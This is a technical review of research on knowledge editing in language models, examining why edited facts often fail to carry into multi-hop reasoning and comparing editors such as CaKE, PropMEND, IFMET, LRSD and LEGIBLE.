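The second fact is harder because the model identifies the bridge entity too late to look the fact up in the lower layers, where a fact it has only seen alone is available. When a question requires only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues found that for single facts, a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly. For two-hop questions it did much worse at that layer, which suggests that the upper layers were doing more than passing the answer along.

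The linear formula shows only a correlation, but Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation directly. They trained only the upper layers on the 2,000 unpractised facts, with hidden states as input instead of the usual symbols, and included no two-hop examples. Accuracy in the last two rows of the table rose substantially, which supports their explanation over the idea that the model simply needed to see more combinations.

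The looped model fixes the problem without this extra training. After the first pass finds the bridge entity, the same layers run again and can look up the second fact as if the question had named that entity. Looping also worked on questions in ordinary language built from Wikidata, though less completely. A GPT-style looped model correctly answered 79% of the questions with an unpractised second fact and 66% of those with two unpractised facts. A Llama-style version scored 74% and 62%.

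This account may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' attempt to store the facts in the right order across layers failed. They trained the upper layers on Hay's birthplace using text that contained the word "Hay". The fact may have been stored in the right layers but still have required an internal state that occurs only when the model reads the name.

Visible reasoning has much the same effect as a loop, because the bridge entity, once written, goes back into the model as input at the first layer. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, used almost the same artificial world and trained an eight-layer model to predict the bridge entity before the answer. This model became nearly perfect at combining facts it had only seen alone, while a model trained to answer directly failed. Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit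 on a model's error, which grows as the test questions differ more from the training data. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the error is high, so the evidence that direct training fails comes from the experiments.

### How far this carries over to editing

When an edit makes Lena Hart Japanese, the head-of-state question uses that new fact first and then a second fact, who heads Japan, which the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining probably included many texts that combine this second fact with others. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, an unpractised fact is followed by a practised one, which is a case their standard model could learn to handle. Their results therefore give no reason to think that an edited model can't answer bridge questions. This is consistent with Balesni and colleagues' partial success with invented people and real things, and with AlphaEdit's good results on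 bridge questions in Shi's tests.

Combining facts is likely to be harder when the edit changes the second fact. Suppose an edit gives Japan a new head of state, and the question mentions only "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of". The model needs a second fact that training never combined with another, which may partly explain why AlphaEdit did so badly on such questions. In the *CaKE* study, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME was right 17% of the time when the edit changed the first fact and 8% when it changed the second. With WISE, which edits a late layer, the pattern was reversed, at 50% for the first fact and 67% for the second. This would be expected if a late edit still takes effect after the model has found the bridge entity.

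Shi's fine-tuned models did well even when the edit changed the second fact, so they fit the pattern less closely. But fine-tuning tends to spread the new answer to unrelated questions, so these models may often be right without identifying the bridge entity.

Balesni and colleagues' complete failures involved two new facts, so they bear most directly on chains of two edits, such as the WALL-E question in MQuAKE. Even there the comparison is loose. Their models learned the facts in a single round of fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues' model was trained on symbols, with each practised fact appearing in about 14 training combinations on average. Nobody knows how often the training text of a commercial model combines a given fact with others. Also, unlike the subjects of most edits, the invented people have no memorized original answer that competes with the new one.

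### Stories and practice questions

If models need practice in using facts, editors can add it to the training text. But if that practice includes the conclusions being tested, a high score may only show that the model remembers them.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, built an elaborate version of this approach. For each edit, Google's Gemini 3 writes a short news story that explains how the new fact came about. The model to be edited then writes dozens of questions that require the new fact along with something it already knows, and a filter removes those that don't need the new fact. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. Training minimizes

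KL(p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q))

where q is the question, r the response and c the story, p is the teacher's distribution over responses and p′ the student's. In 10% of cases the student sees the story too.

Gao and colleagues compared this with a control that used the same stories and teacher but only direct questions about the new fact. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly without writing out steps. FictBio uses realistic changes to officeholders, company heads and headquarters. ReCoE includes tasks such as counting and comparing.

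| Training questions | FictBio | FictBio, several new facts | MQuAKE | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 88.7 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| Multi-hop | 93.8 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 78.9 |

The gain on MQuAKE is large, but the training text may well have included many of the tested conclusions. For an edit that made Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, the practice questions asked for the capital, currency and official language of his country, which are the kinds of facts MQuAKE tests. The filter checks only whether a question needs the new fact, so it can let through practice questions that resemble test questions. Scores hardly changed when Gao and colleagues reworded the test questions, for example as multiple choice. This suggests the model hadn't just memorized the wording, but it could still have memorized the conclusions.

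On FictBio, many answers are the new name introduced by an edit. One edit makes the fictional Eleanor Sterling head of the British government, and the practice questions include who leads the country where Shakespeare was born. A typical test question asks who heads the government of some other person's country. The model has to work out the country, but the answer is still Sterling's name.

The questions that combine several new facts are a better test, because the model wrote its practice questions for one fact at a time. But there are only 32 of them, so the difference between 71.9% and 62.5% is three questions. Some are also partly guessable. One asks who leads the country of "the famous fast food restaurant" whose chief executive is Robert Sterling, another invented person. A model could guess the United States without knowing anything about him. When Qwen3 wrote out its steps, the scores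 rose to 99.0% with multi-hop training and 84.4% with direct training.

On MQuAKE, where the edits are deliberately implausible, written steps instead lowered the score from 89.0% to 43.6%, because the model sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional and then used the old one. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. The stories also mattered here, because when the teacher saw only a bare statement of the new fact, its reasoning sometimes noted that the statement conflicted with reality but accepted it anyway. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

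### Practice with made-up details

*CaKE* takes more care to keep the test out of the training text. Its practice tasks attach arbitrary details to the new fact. When the edit makes someone a Japanese citizen, one task describes three people in red, blue and green clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page where the person's country appears. The first task requires the model to identify the person before using the new fact, and the second requires it to start from the new fact and use it to find something else. Neither task mentions Tokyo or the Emperor. The method then fine-tunes small matrices in every layer on these tasks and on plain restatements of the fact.

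On MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B scored 57% with this method, compared with 28% for plain fine-tuning and 18% for ROME. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61%, compared with 25% for plain fine-tuning. These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of the practice tasks because the fine-tuned models hadn't learned the facts well. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models answered only 66% and 35% of the single-fact questions correctly, while both models trained with the practice tasks answered 91% correctly. The results for Llama-3-70B are more informative because both versions answered about 93% of the single-fact questions correctly. The practice tasks raised its multi-hop accuracy from 53% to 65%.

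The training text contained the answers to many test questions, though not the tested conclusions themselves. The clothes task trains the model to give the edit's new object in response to an indirect description, and most of MQuAKE's two-hop questions require the same response. This may be why Shi's re-test in November 2026 found no significant gain on bridge questions.

### Training the editor

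Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, moved the practice from the edited model to the editor. Their method builds on MEND and its second network, called a hypernetwork. In each round of training, the hypernetwork receives the weight changes computed from a sentence that states a new fact, modifies them and applies them to the model. The researchers then ask the edited model P questions about the fact's consequences and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce

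L = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where aᵢ is the right answer to question qᵢ. A second term penalizes changes to unrelated answers. MEND's training asks only for rewordings of the edited fact at this point. Once the training is over, the hypernetwork needs nothing but the sentence with the new fact, so nobody has to write out the consequences of each edit.

On RippleEdits, a one-billion-parameter Llama model edited with the method answered 22.4% of the questions whose answers weren't in the edit, compared with 12.7% after MEMIT and 9.2% before any editing. When the answer was in the edit, the method scored 75.7%, about the same as ordinary training on the sentence (76.0%).

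Liu and colleagues then built a dataset to test how well the training generalizes. Each edit introduces an invented person or company linked to three well-known entities. For example, one edit includes the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. The main test uses new invented people but the same real entities and relations as in training. Three harder tests use real entities, relations or both that the hypernetwork was not trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

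| Test | Unedited | Best other editor | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised entities and relations | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

The training text could have included "dollar" as the currency of the United States, although it could not have included any conclusion about Adam Jacobson. The training set had 4,000 edits with three real entities each, drawn from fewer than 200, so each entity appeared more than 60 times on average. The hypernetwork may have learned that an edit mentioning the United States should make "dollar", "English" and "Washington" available for questions about the new person. That would require no general ability to connect an edit with the model's other knowledge, and would explain why the score falls so far when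 both the entities and the relations are new.

The kind of training question matters. In a smaller version of the editor, replacing the questions about an edited fact's consequences with rewordings of the fact lowered the score on the main test from 56.7% to 10.6%. More training of the same kind didn't help the editor generalize much. With a hypernetwork about 20 times larger and 30,000 training edits, the full method scored 98.5% on entities and relations seen in training and about 42% when only the entities or only the relations were new. When both were new, it scored 17.8%, almost the same as before.

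## Experiments inside the network on where the new fact is written and read

A model that recalls an edit but can't reason from it may have the new fact in the wrong layers or in a form that the next step of reasoning can't use. Training experiments can't easily separate these explanations. Researchers test them more directly by reading the model's hidden states and replacing some of them while it answers a two-hop question.

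### The same fact at two depths

Suppose an edit moves the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. "What is the capital of Spain?" asks for the new fact directly. "What is the capital of the country where Barcelona is located?" needs it as a second step, and the word "Spain" doesn't appear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that GPT-J looks the fact up at different depths in the two cases. (They are a different group from the ones that built KELE and the eight-layer transformer.)

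Researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of each question. In two-hop questions, the signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15–17 of 28, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21–24. In direct questions, the subject had no such peak. They then altered the hidden state so that the bridge entity's name fell to the bottom of the logit-lens ranking. Doing this in layers 17–19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while doing the same to an unrelated word had no clear effect.

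A similar test on the feed-forward networks pointed to layers 17–21, but it is harder to interpret. According to the paper's main description, the experimenters changed a network's output and measured the effect on that same output, so the model would have no chance to retrieve anything between the change and the measurement.

Locate-then-edit methods usually change early layers, using only the direct question. If the model looks up the same fact in deeper layers when it is the second step of a question, those layers still give the old answer, "Madrid". Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT that edits layers 3–8. The edited model answered 64% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact, but only 3% when it changed the second. Before editing, the model scored 51% and 42% respectively on the original facts. Questions where the first fact is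 edited are bridge questions, so one editor was already doing well on them in 2024.

Their own editor, IFMET, edits the model twice. The first edit is an ordinary PMET edit at the end of the subject's name. The second uses a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and changes layers 16–20 at the prompt's last token so that the model continues with "Hartford". On MQuAKE, without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-J answered 23% of questions correctly after IFMET, compared with 11% after PMET.

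On a smaller set, the full method scored 28% and PMET 16%. The full method's score fell to 18% when the second edit used the direct question, and to 15% when it used the two-hop prompt but changed early layers. The gain therefore required both the deeper layers and the two-hop prompt.

This is good evidence that depth matters, but weaker evidence about reasoning from the new fact. The two-hop prompt trains the model to produce "Hartford" in response to an indirect description, which is what many MQuAKE questions require. Accuracy rose from 7% to 33% when the edits came late in the chain, but only from 12% to 20% when they came early.

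Other studies also find a rough order of steps. In *ACE* (2025), another study of GPT-J, removing 100 neurons from layer 16 reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46%, and removing 100 from layer 18 reduced it by 62%. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) restored the output of one attention head at a time in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The heads that mainly helped recover the bridge entity had a median layer of 23, and those that mainly helped with the final answer had a median layer of 31. But the two steps overlap a good deal, since 31 of the 54 heads with a measurable effect helped with both.

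With longer chains, the order can reverse. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden states from MQuAKE questions into a separate prompt that has the model describe their content. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer. In four-hop questions on Llama-3-8B, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The model seems to represent a tentative answer before it has computed the intermediate steps. Explanations based on layer depth are therefore most reliable for two-hop questions.

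### Writing the fact into other layers

If depth is the problem, editing a different layer should help. Using ROME, He and colleagues wrote the same facts into different layers of GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to reworded direct questions about the edited fact and to two-hop questions.

| Edited layers | First fact edited: direct | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: direct | Second fact edited: two-hop |
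|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

He and colleagues describe three types of failure, including "hopping too late," in which the model needs the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. No single layer therefore suits an edit that may have to serve as either fact. This fits the two-hop columns, where edits to later layers work worse for first facts and better for second facts.

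Late edits also generalize poorly to rewordings. ROME's edit takes effect when the subject produces a key similar to the one used for the edit. The similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. This may explain why accuracy on direct questions also drops.

The remaining failure is overfitting, in which the model answers a bridge question with the edited object. After an edit at layer 5, the model got 85 bridge questions right. When He and colleagues removed the edited object from the possible answers, the number rose to 121, the same as before editing. The size of the effect is uncertain because these counts don't match the accuracies in the table. However, Shi's fine-tuned models also often made this mistake.

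Writing the fact into six layers raised the average of the two two-hop scores from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of this gain came from edits to the second fact, where the answer is the word the edit wrote. Accuracy on bridge questions fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The edit also spread far beyond its target, lowering the score for preserving neighboring facts on CounterFact from 76% to 17%. A model that outputs "Spain" for almost any prompt will be correct whenever the answer is "Spain". The extra copies therefore made the new fact easier to trigger without helping the model reason from it.

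### Moving a state from one layer to another

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, asked whether a fine-tuned model already contains the information it needs for reasoning, but in layers where the reasoning can't use it. They call the difference between a model's ability to recall a fact and its ability to reason from it the "knowing-using gap".

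They trained six Qwen and Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on about 1,000 biomedical or academic facts at a time. For example, a model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A two-hop question then asks which drug targets the genes active in the embryo. Both facts are usually new to the model, since before this training the models could answer at most 6% of direct questions about single facts. After training, the models recalled 97–100% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the two-hop questions correctly.

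Part of the gap between memorizing new facts and reasoning from them is a delay. In separate runs, Dai and colleagues trained models only on the facts behind one two-hop question. When they trained small added matrices, the models had memorized the facts after about ten passes through the data. About a third could answer the two-hop question by the end of training, usually five or six passes after memorizing the facts. The others may have failed because little error remains to drive further changes once a model answers the training questions correctly.

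To look for unused information, Dai and colleagues developed "self-patching":

1. Run the trained model on the two-hop question and store the hidden state at the first entity ("embryo") in one layer.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite the state at "embryo" in a different layer with the stored one.
3. Let the model finish and check its answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Self-patching reuses a state stored from the model's own run on the same question, so it adds no outside information. It multiplied accuracy on two-hop questions by 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and the subject area. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%. The most useful states came from early or late layers and worked best when moved to the middle layers.

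These scores are upper bounds, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each question had 784 possible pairs. The main control inserted a state from an unrelated question and reached 19%, but it inserted each state at the layer it came from, so it had only 28 chances per question.

A more convincing control patches at a random token. Among questions that models had failed, this recovered 14%, compared with 64% for patching at the first entity. If both searches covered the same pairs of layers, luck can't explain most of the difference. Many of these models probably contain usable information in another layer, but the experiment doesn't show how often a single pair of layers, fixed in advance, would recover the answer.

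Dai and colleagues then built the idea into training, which removes the need to know the answer. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

h_mid is the first entity's state halfway through the network, and h_late is its state three quarters of the way through. Training pulls h_mid toward h_late, which it treats as fixed. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. Two small Llama models gained only about two percentage points each.

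The gains held across repeated runs, but they don't clearly support the explanation that facts get stuck in late layers. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 toward layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for plain fine-tuning. If the benefit came only from bringing late information forward, the reverse pull should have helped less.

### Where the next step reads the bridge entity

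Shi argues that fine-tuning writes the new fact in the wrong form. It trains the model to output "Japan" after a sentence about Lena Hart's citizenship. But the model can find her head of state only if its internal state at "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of" resembles its state after the word "Japan". Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar mismatch for invented facts, and Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer transformer began to combine facts once different routes to an entity produced interchangeable states. Shi tested the idea on edits to real models.

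Shi first tested when the model uses the bridge entity, using prompts such as "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart is" and replacing the hidden state at the end of the description, one layer at a time. The replacement came from the unedited model reading a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Italy". In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state in one of layers 2–10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Naming the country in the prompt gave 34%, which is low because the test included facts the model didn't know. Replacements in late layers had little effect because the model had already begun looking up the second fact.

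To find out when Qwen2.5-7B stops using the bridge, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to it from a given layer onward. Of the questions the model normally got right, it still answered 86% correctly when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24. The model therefore starts reading the bridge in its early or middle layers and continues until about layer 24 of 28, a range Shi calls the reading window.

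The next measurement was how closely the bridge state resembles the new entity after an edit:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the state at the bridge in the test question and e is the unedited model's state when it reads the new entity's name. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before editing, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. The edited models could state the new fact, but at the point where the next step reads the bridge, its state had moved slightly further from the new entity. It was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 37–38% of questions, up from 23% before editing.

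The fine-tuned model's wrong answers are consistent with these mixed results. After an edit that made gelato a Portuguese invention, the model still gave the capital of gelato's country of origin as Rome, which follows from the old bridge entity, Italy. After an edit that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, it gave her country's official language as "Latvia", which just repeats the new object.

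Shi then replaced only the bridge state in edited models with the state for the new entity, which restored much of the lost accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline methods' accuracy on bridge questions written as sentences to complete rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. It reached 35–45% on Llama-3-8B and 45–51% on Qwen3-8B. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

The patch shows that the model can still look up Japan's head of state after the edit, so damage to the second step isn't the main problem. The reverse test supports this, since putting the old entity back at the bridge reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31% in models whose edits had composed well. But because the patch supplies "Japan" from outside, it can't show that fine-tuning stored the new fact in a usable form anywhere.

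### Training the bridge to look like the new entity

LEGIBLE, Shi's editor, adds this requirement to fine-tuning. The edited model first generates a few descriptions of the bridge, such as "Lena Hart's country of citizenship". Training then reduces

L_read = ‖hₜ(d) − eₜ(o)‖² / ‖eₜ(o)‖²

where d is a description, hₜ(d) is the edited model's state at its last token in layer t, and eₜ(o) is the unedited model's state at the end of "This is about Japan". A second term, L_keep, holds the same kind of description in place for three other people, so that their countries don't become Japan too. The full loss is

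L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual fine-tuning loss on the edit and its rewordings, and w is 3 in the main tests. Layer t is the last layer of the reading window. Matching the states at the window's first layer worked less well because the bridge's state drifted away from the new entity's in later layers.

The training text contains no two-hop questions. About a quarter of the test questions contain one of the training descriptions word for word, but Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well on the others (69% versus 75%). The table shows percentage accuracy on the same 213 bridge questions.

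| Method | What it does to the bridge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRSD | Matches the subject's middle state to its own late state | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| Input-word loss | Matches the bridge to the new name's input vector | 26 | 15 | 20 |
| CaKE | No direct target; adds practice tasks | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Output-word loss | Trains the bridge to predict the new name | 29 | 26 | 30 |
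| Fine-tuning | No direct target | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Self-distillation | No direct target; adds multi-hop practice questions | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| BRACE | No direct target; adds descriptions before names | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| AlphaEdit | No direct target; edits at the subject's name | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| Unedited model, original facts | – | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| LEGIBLE | Matches the state for reading the new name | 71 | 62 | 63 |

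These methods differ in many ways, so Shi also varied only LEGIBLE's target. Accuracy was 22–23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output the new name, and 15–23% when it was the state for reading an unrelated entity. It was 49–67% when the target was a state taken from a prompt in which the model was about to copy the name. That state predicts the name but also contains the result of having read it. The comparison is strong evidence that the form of the bridge matters, and that extra training at the right place isn't enough.

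Models edited with fine-tuning, CaKE or the output-word loss also answered more questions correctly when the bridge resembled the new entity in most of the reading window (36–45%, compared with 14–24% otherwise). None of these methods trained the bridge to match the model's state when reading the new name. Across 18 trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge's resemblance to the new entity correlated with accuracy at 0.95, though several versions were variants of LEGIBLE and so not independent.

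A model can reason better from an edited fact than from facts it learned in pretraining. Shi suggests that this is because ordinary facts often have poor bridge states too. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, without changing their content. On questions with new second facts and unfamiliar wording, where the model could answer both single steps, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 57%. The unedited model's score is therefore a useful baseline, but an edited model can exceed it.

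LEGIBLE also improved accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions, which rely on a new fact linking an invented person to a real thing. Shi trained each model on 20 such facts at a time and asked 1,380 questions in all. Llama-3-8B scored 17% after fine-tuning, 22% with the better of Balesni's two added losses and 49% with LEGIBLE. It scored 67% when the question named the real thing directly. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-7B were 11%, 20%, 41% and 66%. The second fact in these questions came from pretraining. Balesni's complete failures involved two newly learned facts, and LEGIBLE hasn't been tested on such pairs, though Shi describes the result as lifting the two-hop curse.

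AlphaEdit did well on bridge questions without any target for the bridge. It changes early layers at the end of the subject's name, and later tokens can then pick up the changed state. With AlphaEdit, the bridge resembled the new entity in 68% of the reading window, compared with 84% for LEGIBLE. A weak version of LEGIBLE with a similar share (67%) had almost the same accuracy as AlphaEdit (51% versus 53%).

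This only works if the question names the edited subject, which is why AlphaEdit scored 6–12% when the edit changed only the second fact. When the edit changed only the first fact, AlphaEdit scored 58% on Qwen2.5-7B, 30% on Llama-3-8B and 39% on Qwen3-8B, though the Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B scores come from only 23 questions each. PMET and early-layer ROME show the same pattern on GPT-J. LEGIBLE, which trains matrices in every layer, scored 73–94% when the edit changed only the second fact, but in that case the correct answer is the word the edit trained the model to output.

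### Conflicting results

The clearest conflict is over LRSD. It improved accuracy in all four models that Dai and colleagues trained, but in Shi's comparison it did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three models. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Dai's test of LRSD | Shi's test of LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Facts trained together | About 1,000 | One edit case at a time |
| First fact | New to the model | Replaces an old answer |
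| Second fact | Also newly trained | Known from pretraining |
| Model size | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion parameters |
| Correct answer | Whole output must match | Right name anywhere in a short output |
| Accuracy, fine-tuning | 9–13% | 30% |
| Accuracy, LRSD | 11–19% | 11–25% |

The source of the second fact may matter most. In Shi's tests, LRSD damaged the models badly. Llama-3-8B kept only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known, compared with 65% after fine-tuning. A model in that condition can't be expected to know who heads Japan, even if its bridge is intact. Dai and colleagues trained both facts and measured recall of only those facts, so a similar loss of older knowledge would hardly have affected their scores.

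The number of facts could explain the damage. With a single subject, a model can satisfy LRSD's penalty through a crude change that affects everything, but with 1,000 facts it has to keep many subjects distinct. Shi also used LRSD's published settings without adjusting them for single edits, so the comparison shows that those settings transfer badly but doesn't show that the underlying idea is wrong.

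Dai and colleagues also found that self-patching scored higher than visible reasoning. On the biomedical questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% when it wrote out two steps and 50% with the best patch. The comparison favored the patch, which had hundreds of attempts and a grader who knew the answer, while the written reasoning had one attempt. The grader also marked any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong. On another task, where the model had to find an entity shared by two facts, asking for written steps lowered its score from 77% to 40%, which suggests a problem with the prompt or format. Balesni and colleagues' models did well with written steps after learning two new facts, so Dai and colleagues' result is weak evidence against visible reasoning.

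The ranking of editors varies between studies too. Zhao and colleagues built an editor, MCircKE, that trains only the parts of the network that a gradient-based search links to the multi-hop question. On Qwen2.5-7B it answered 46% of MQuAKE questions, compared with 39% for ROME, 35% for CaKE and 31% for fine-tuning. In Shi's two-hop cases, fine-tuning and CaKE scored above 70% overall. Much of this difference probably comes from the training, since Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model recalled only 36% of the edited facts. Their test also included longer chains. MCircKE's search starts from the chain of facts that the test will use, which gives it an advantage an editor wouldn't normally have.

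A decisive test of the two explanations would train the same models on one fact and on 1,000, with second facts that are either new or already known. It would tune LRSD and LEGIBLE on separate questions and measure how much other knowledge the models retain. Experimenters would then use some questions to choose a single pair of layers and test two patches on the rest. One patch would insert the fine-tuned model's own state from another layer, and the other would insert the unedited model's state for reading the new entity. If both patches restored the answers about equally well, the network would already contain the new fact in a usable form but in the wrong layer, as Dai and colleagues propose. If only the second patch worked, fine-tuning would not have produced the state required for the next step, as Shi argues.

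## Edited models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes out its steps does not have to pass the bridge entity from one lookup to the next inside the network. If asked for the head of state of Lena Hart's country, the edited model can first write "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", the kind of sentence that the edit makes more likely. It then reads "Japan" from its own text and only has to recall who heads Japan, which it learned in pretraining.

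When an edited model writes out its reasoning, it has to recall the new fact while answering a different question and then stay consistent with it. After writing "Japan", it might add that Lena Hart plays for the Azzurre, that the Azzurre represent Italy, and that she must therefore be Italian. In ThinkEval, the tester has to combine such facts from the model's answers, but a model that reasons at length could combine them itself.

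### Early tests with written steps

In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced ReCoE, a benchmark of 5,037 questions that require six kinds of reasoning: superlatives, comparisons, sorting, counting, adding counts and subtracting them. One question is how many more provinces Mexico has than Canada. Unlike the question about Lena Hart's head of state, such questions don't always spell out the facts they depend on. Hua and colleagues generated false facts that would change each answer, then edited those facts into three sizes of Tülu, an instruction-tuned version of Llama.

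They split the probability of a right answer into two factors:

P′(a | q) = P′(F | q) · P′(a | q, F)

Here q is the question, F the set of new facts, a the answer they imply and P′ the edited model's probability. The first factor is the chance that the model recalls the new facts while answering. The second is the chance that it reaches the right conclusion once it has written them down. The formula ignores lucky guesses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models moved from the original answer to the new one.

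| Source of the new facts | 7B: immediate | 7B: written steps | 13B: immediate | 13B: written steps | 33B: immediate | 33B: written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 25 | 31 | 28 | 45 | 39 | 55 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| MEMIT | 9 | 3 | 10 | 6 | – | – |

Fine-tuning generally made sentences stating the new facts more probable than sentences stating the original ones, but the facts the models wrote down when reasoning seldom matched the edits. Fine-tuning affected their logic less. The 7B model's conclusion followed from the facts it had written in 81% of its answers, compared with 87% before editing.

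After MEMIT that figure was 15%, so the edits had damaged the reasoning itself, which probably explains why writing out the steps lowered MEMIT's scores. ReCoE is a difficult test for MEMIT because many of the dataset's facts have a complicated subject, such as an event, instead of a simple name. Hua and colleagues were also testing MEMIT as a way to insert facts in bulk. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single clean edit.

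Even the apparent benefit of written steps for fine-tuning is doubtful. The fine-tuned 7B model's overall score rose from 8% to 14% when it wrote out its steps, but the gain came entirely from comparison questions. It scored 51% on those and under 9% on every other kind. Some comparison questions offer only two options, so a confused model can pick the new answer by chance.

### Edited models in ordinary chat

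Two years later, the results for some editors looked much better. Ye and colleagues argue that fitting an edit does not determine a model's other answers, and they expected the model's own ability to combine facts to determine much of what the edit leaves open. They made one false edit at a time to each of four chat models, then asked multi-hop questions as a user would, in the model's normal chat format and without requesting step-by-step reasoning. One edit changed the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia, so when the model was asked which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, the right answer became cheesesteak.

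A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for "factuality". A reply earned 5 if it clearly used the new fact and reached a conclusion that followed from it. It earned 0 if it used the original fact, rejected the new one or was empty. To check these scores, people scored 100 replies by the same rules. Their average was 3.17, compared with DeepSeek's 3.21, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. The table gives the averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

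| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME averaged 65.8, but most replies received either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%), so the model usually either used the new fact properly or didn't use it at all. In one reply that scored zero, the same model edited with MEMIT stated the new fact, retracted it and answered from the original one.

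Most correct replies included written steps. Of the ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B's correct replies, 81.3% gave the first fact and then the second, compared with 75% before editing. Most of the rest gave the final answer outright, or gave it first and explained it afterwards. The replies read naturally, sometimes because the model invented supporting details. After an edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B placed it in the canton of Aargau, a detail that wasn't in the edit, and then correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages.

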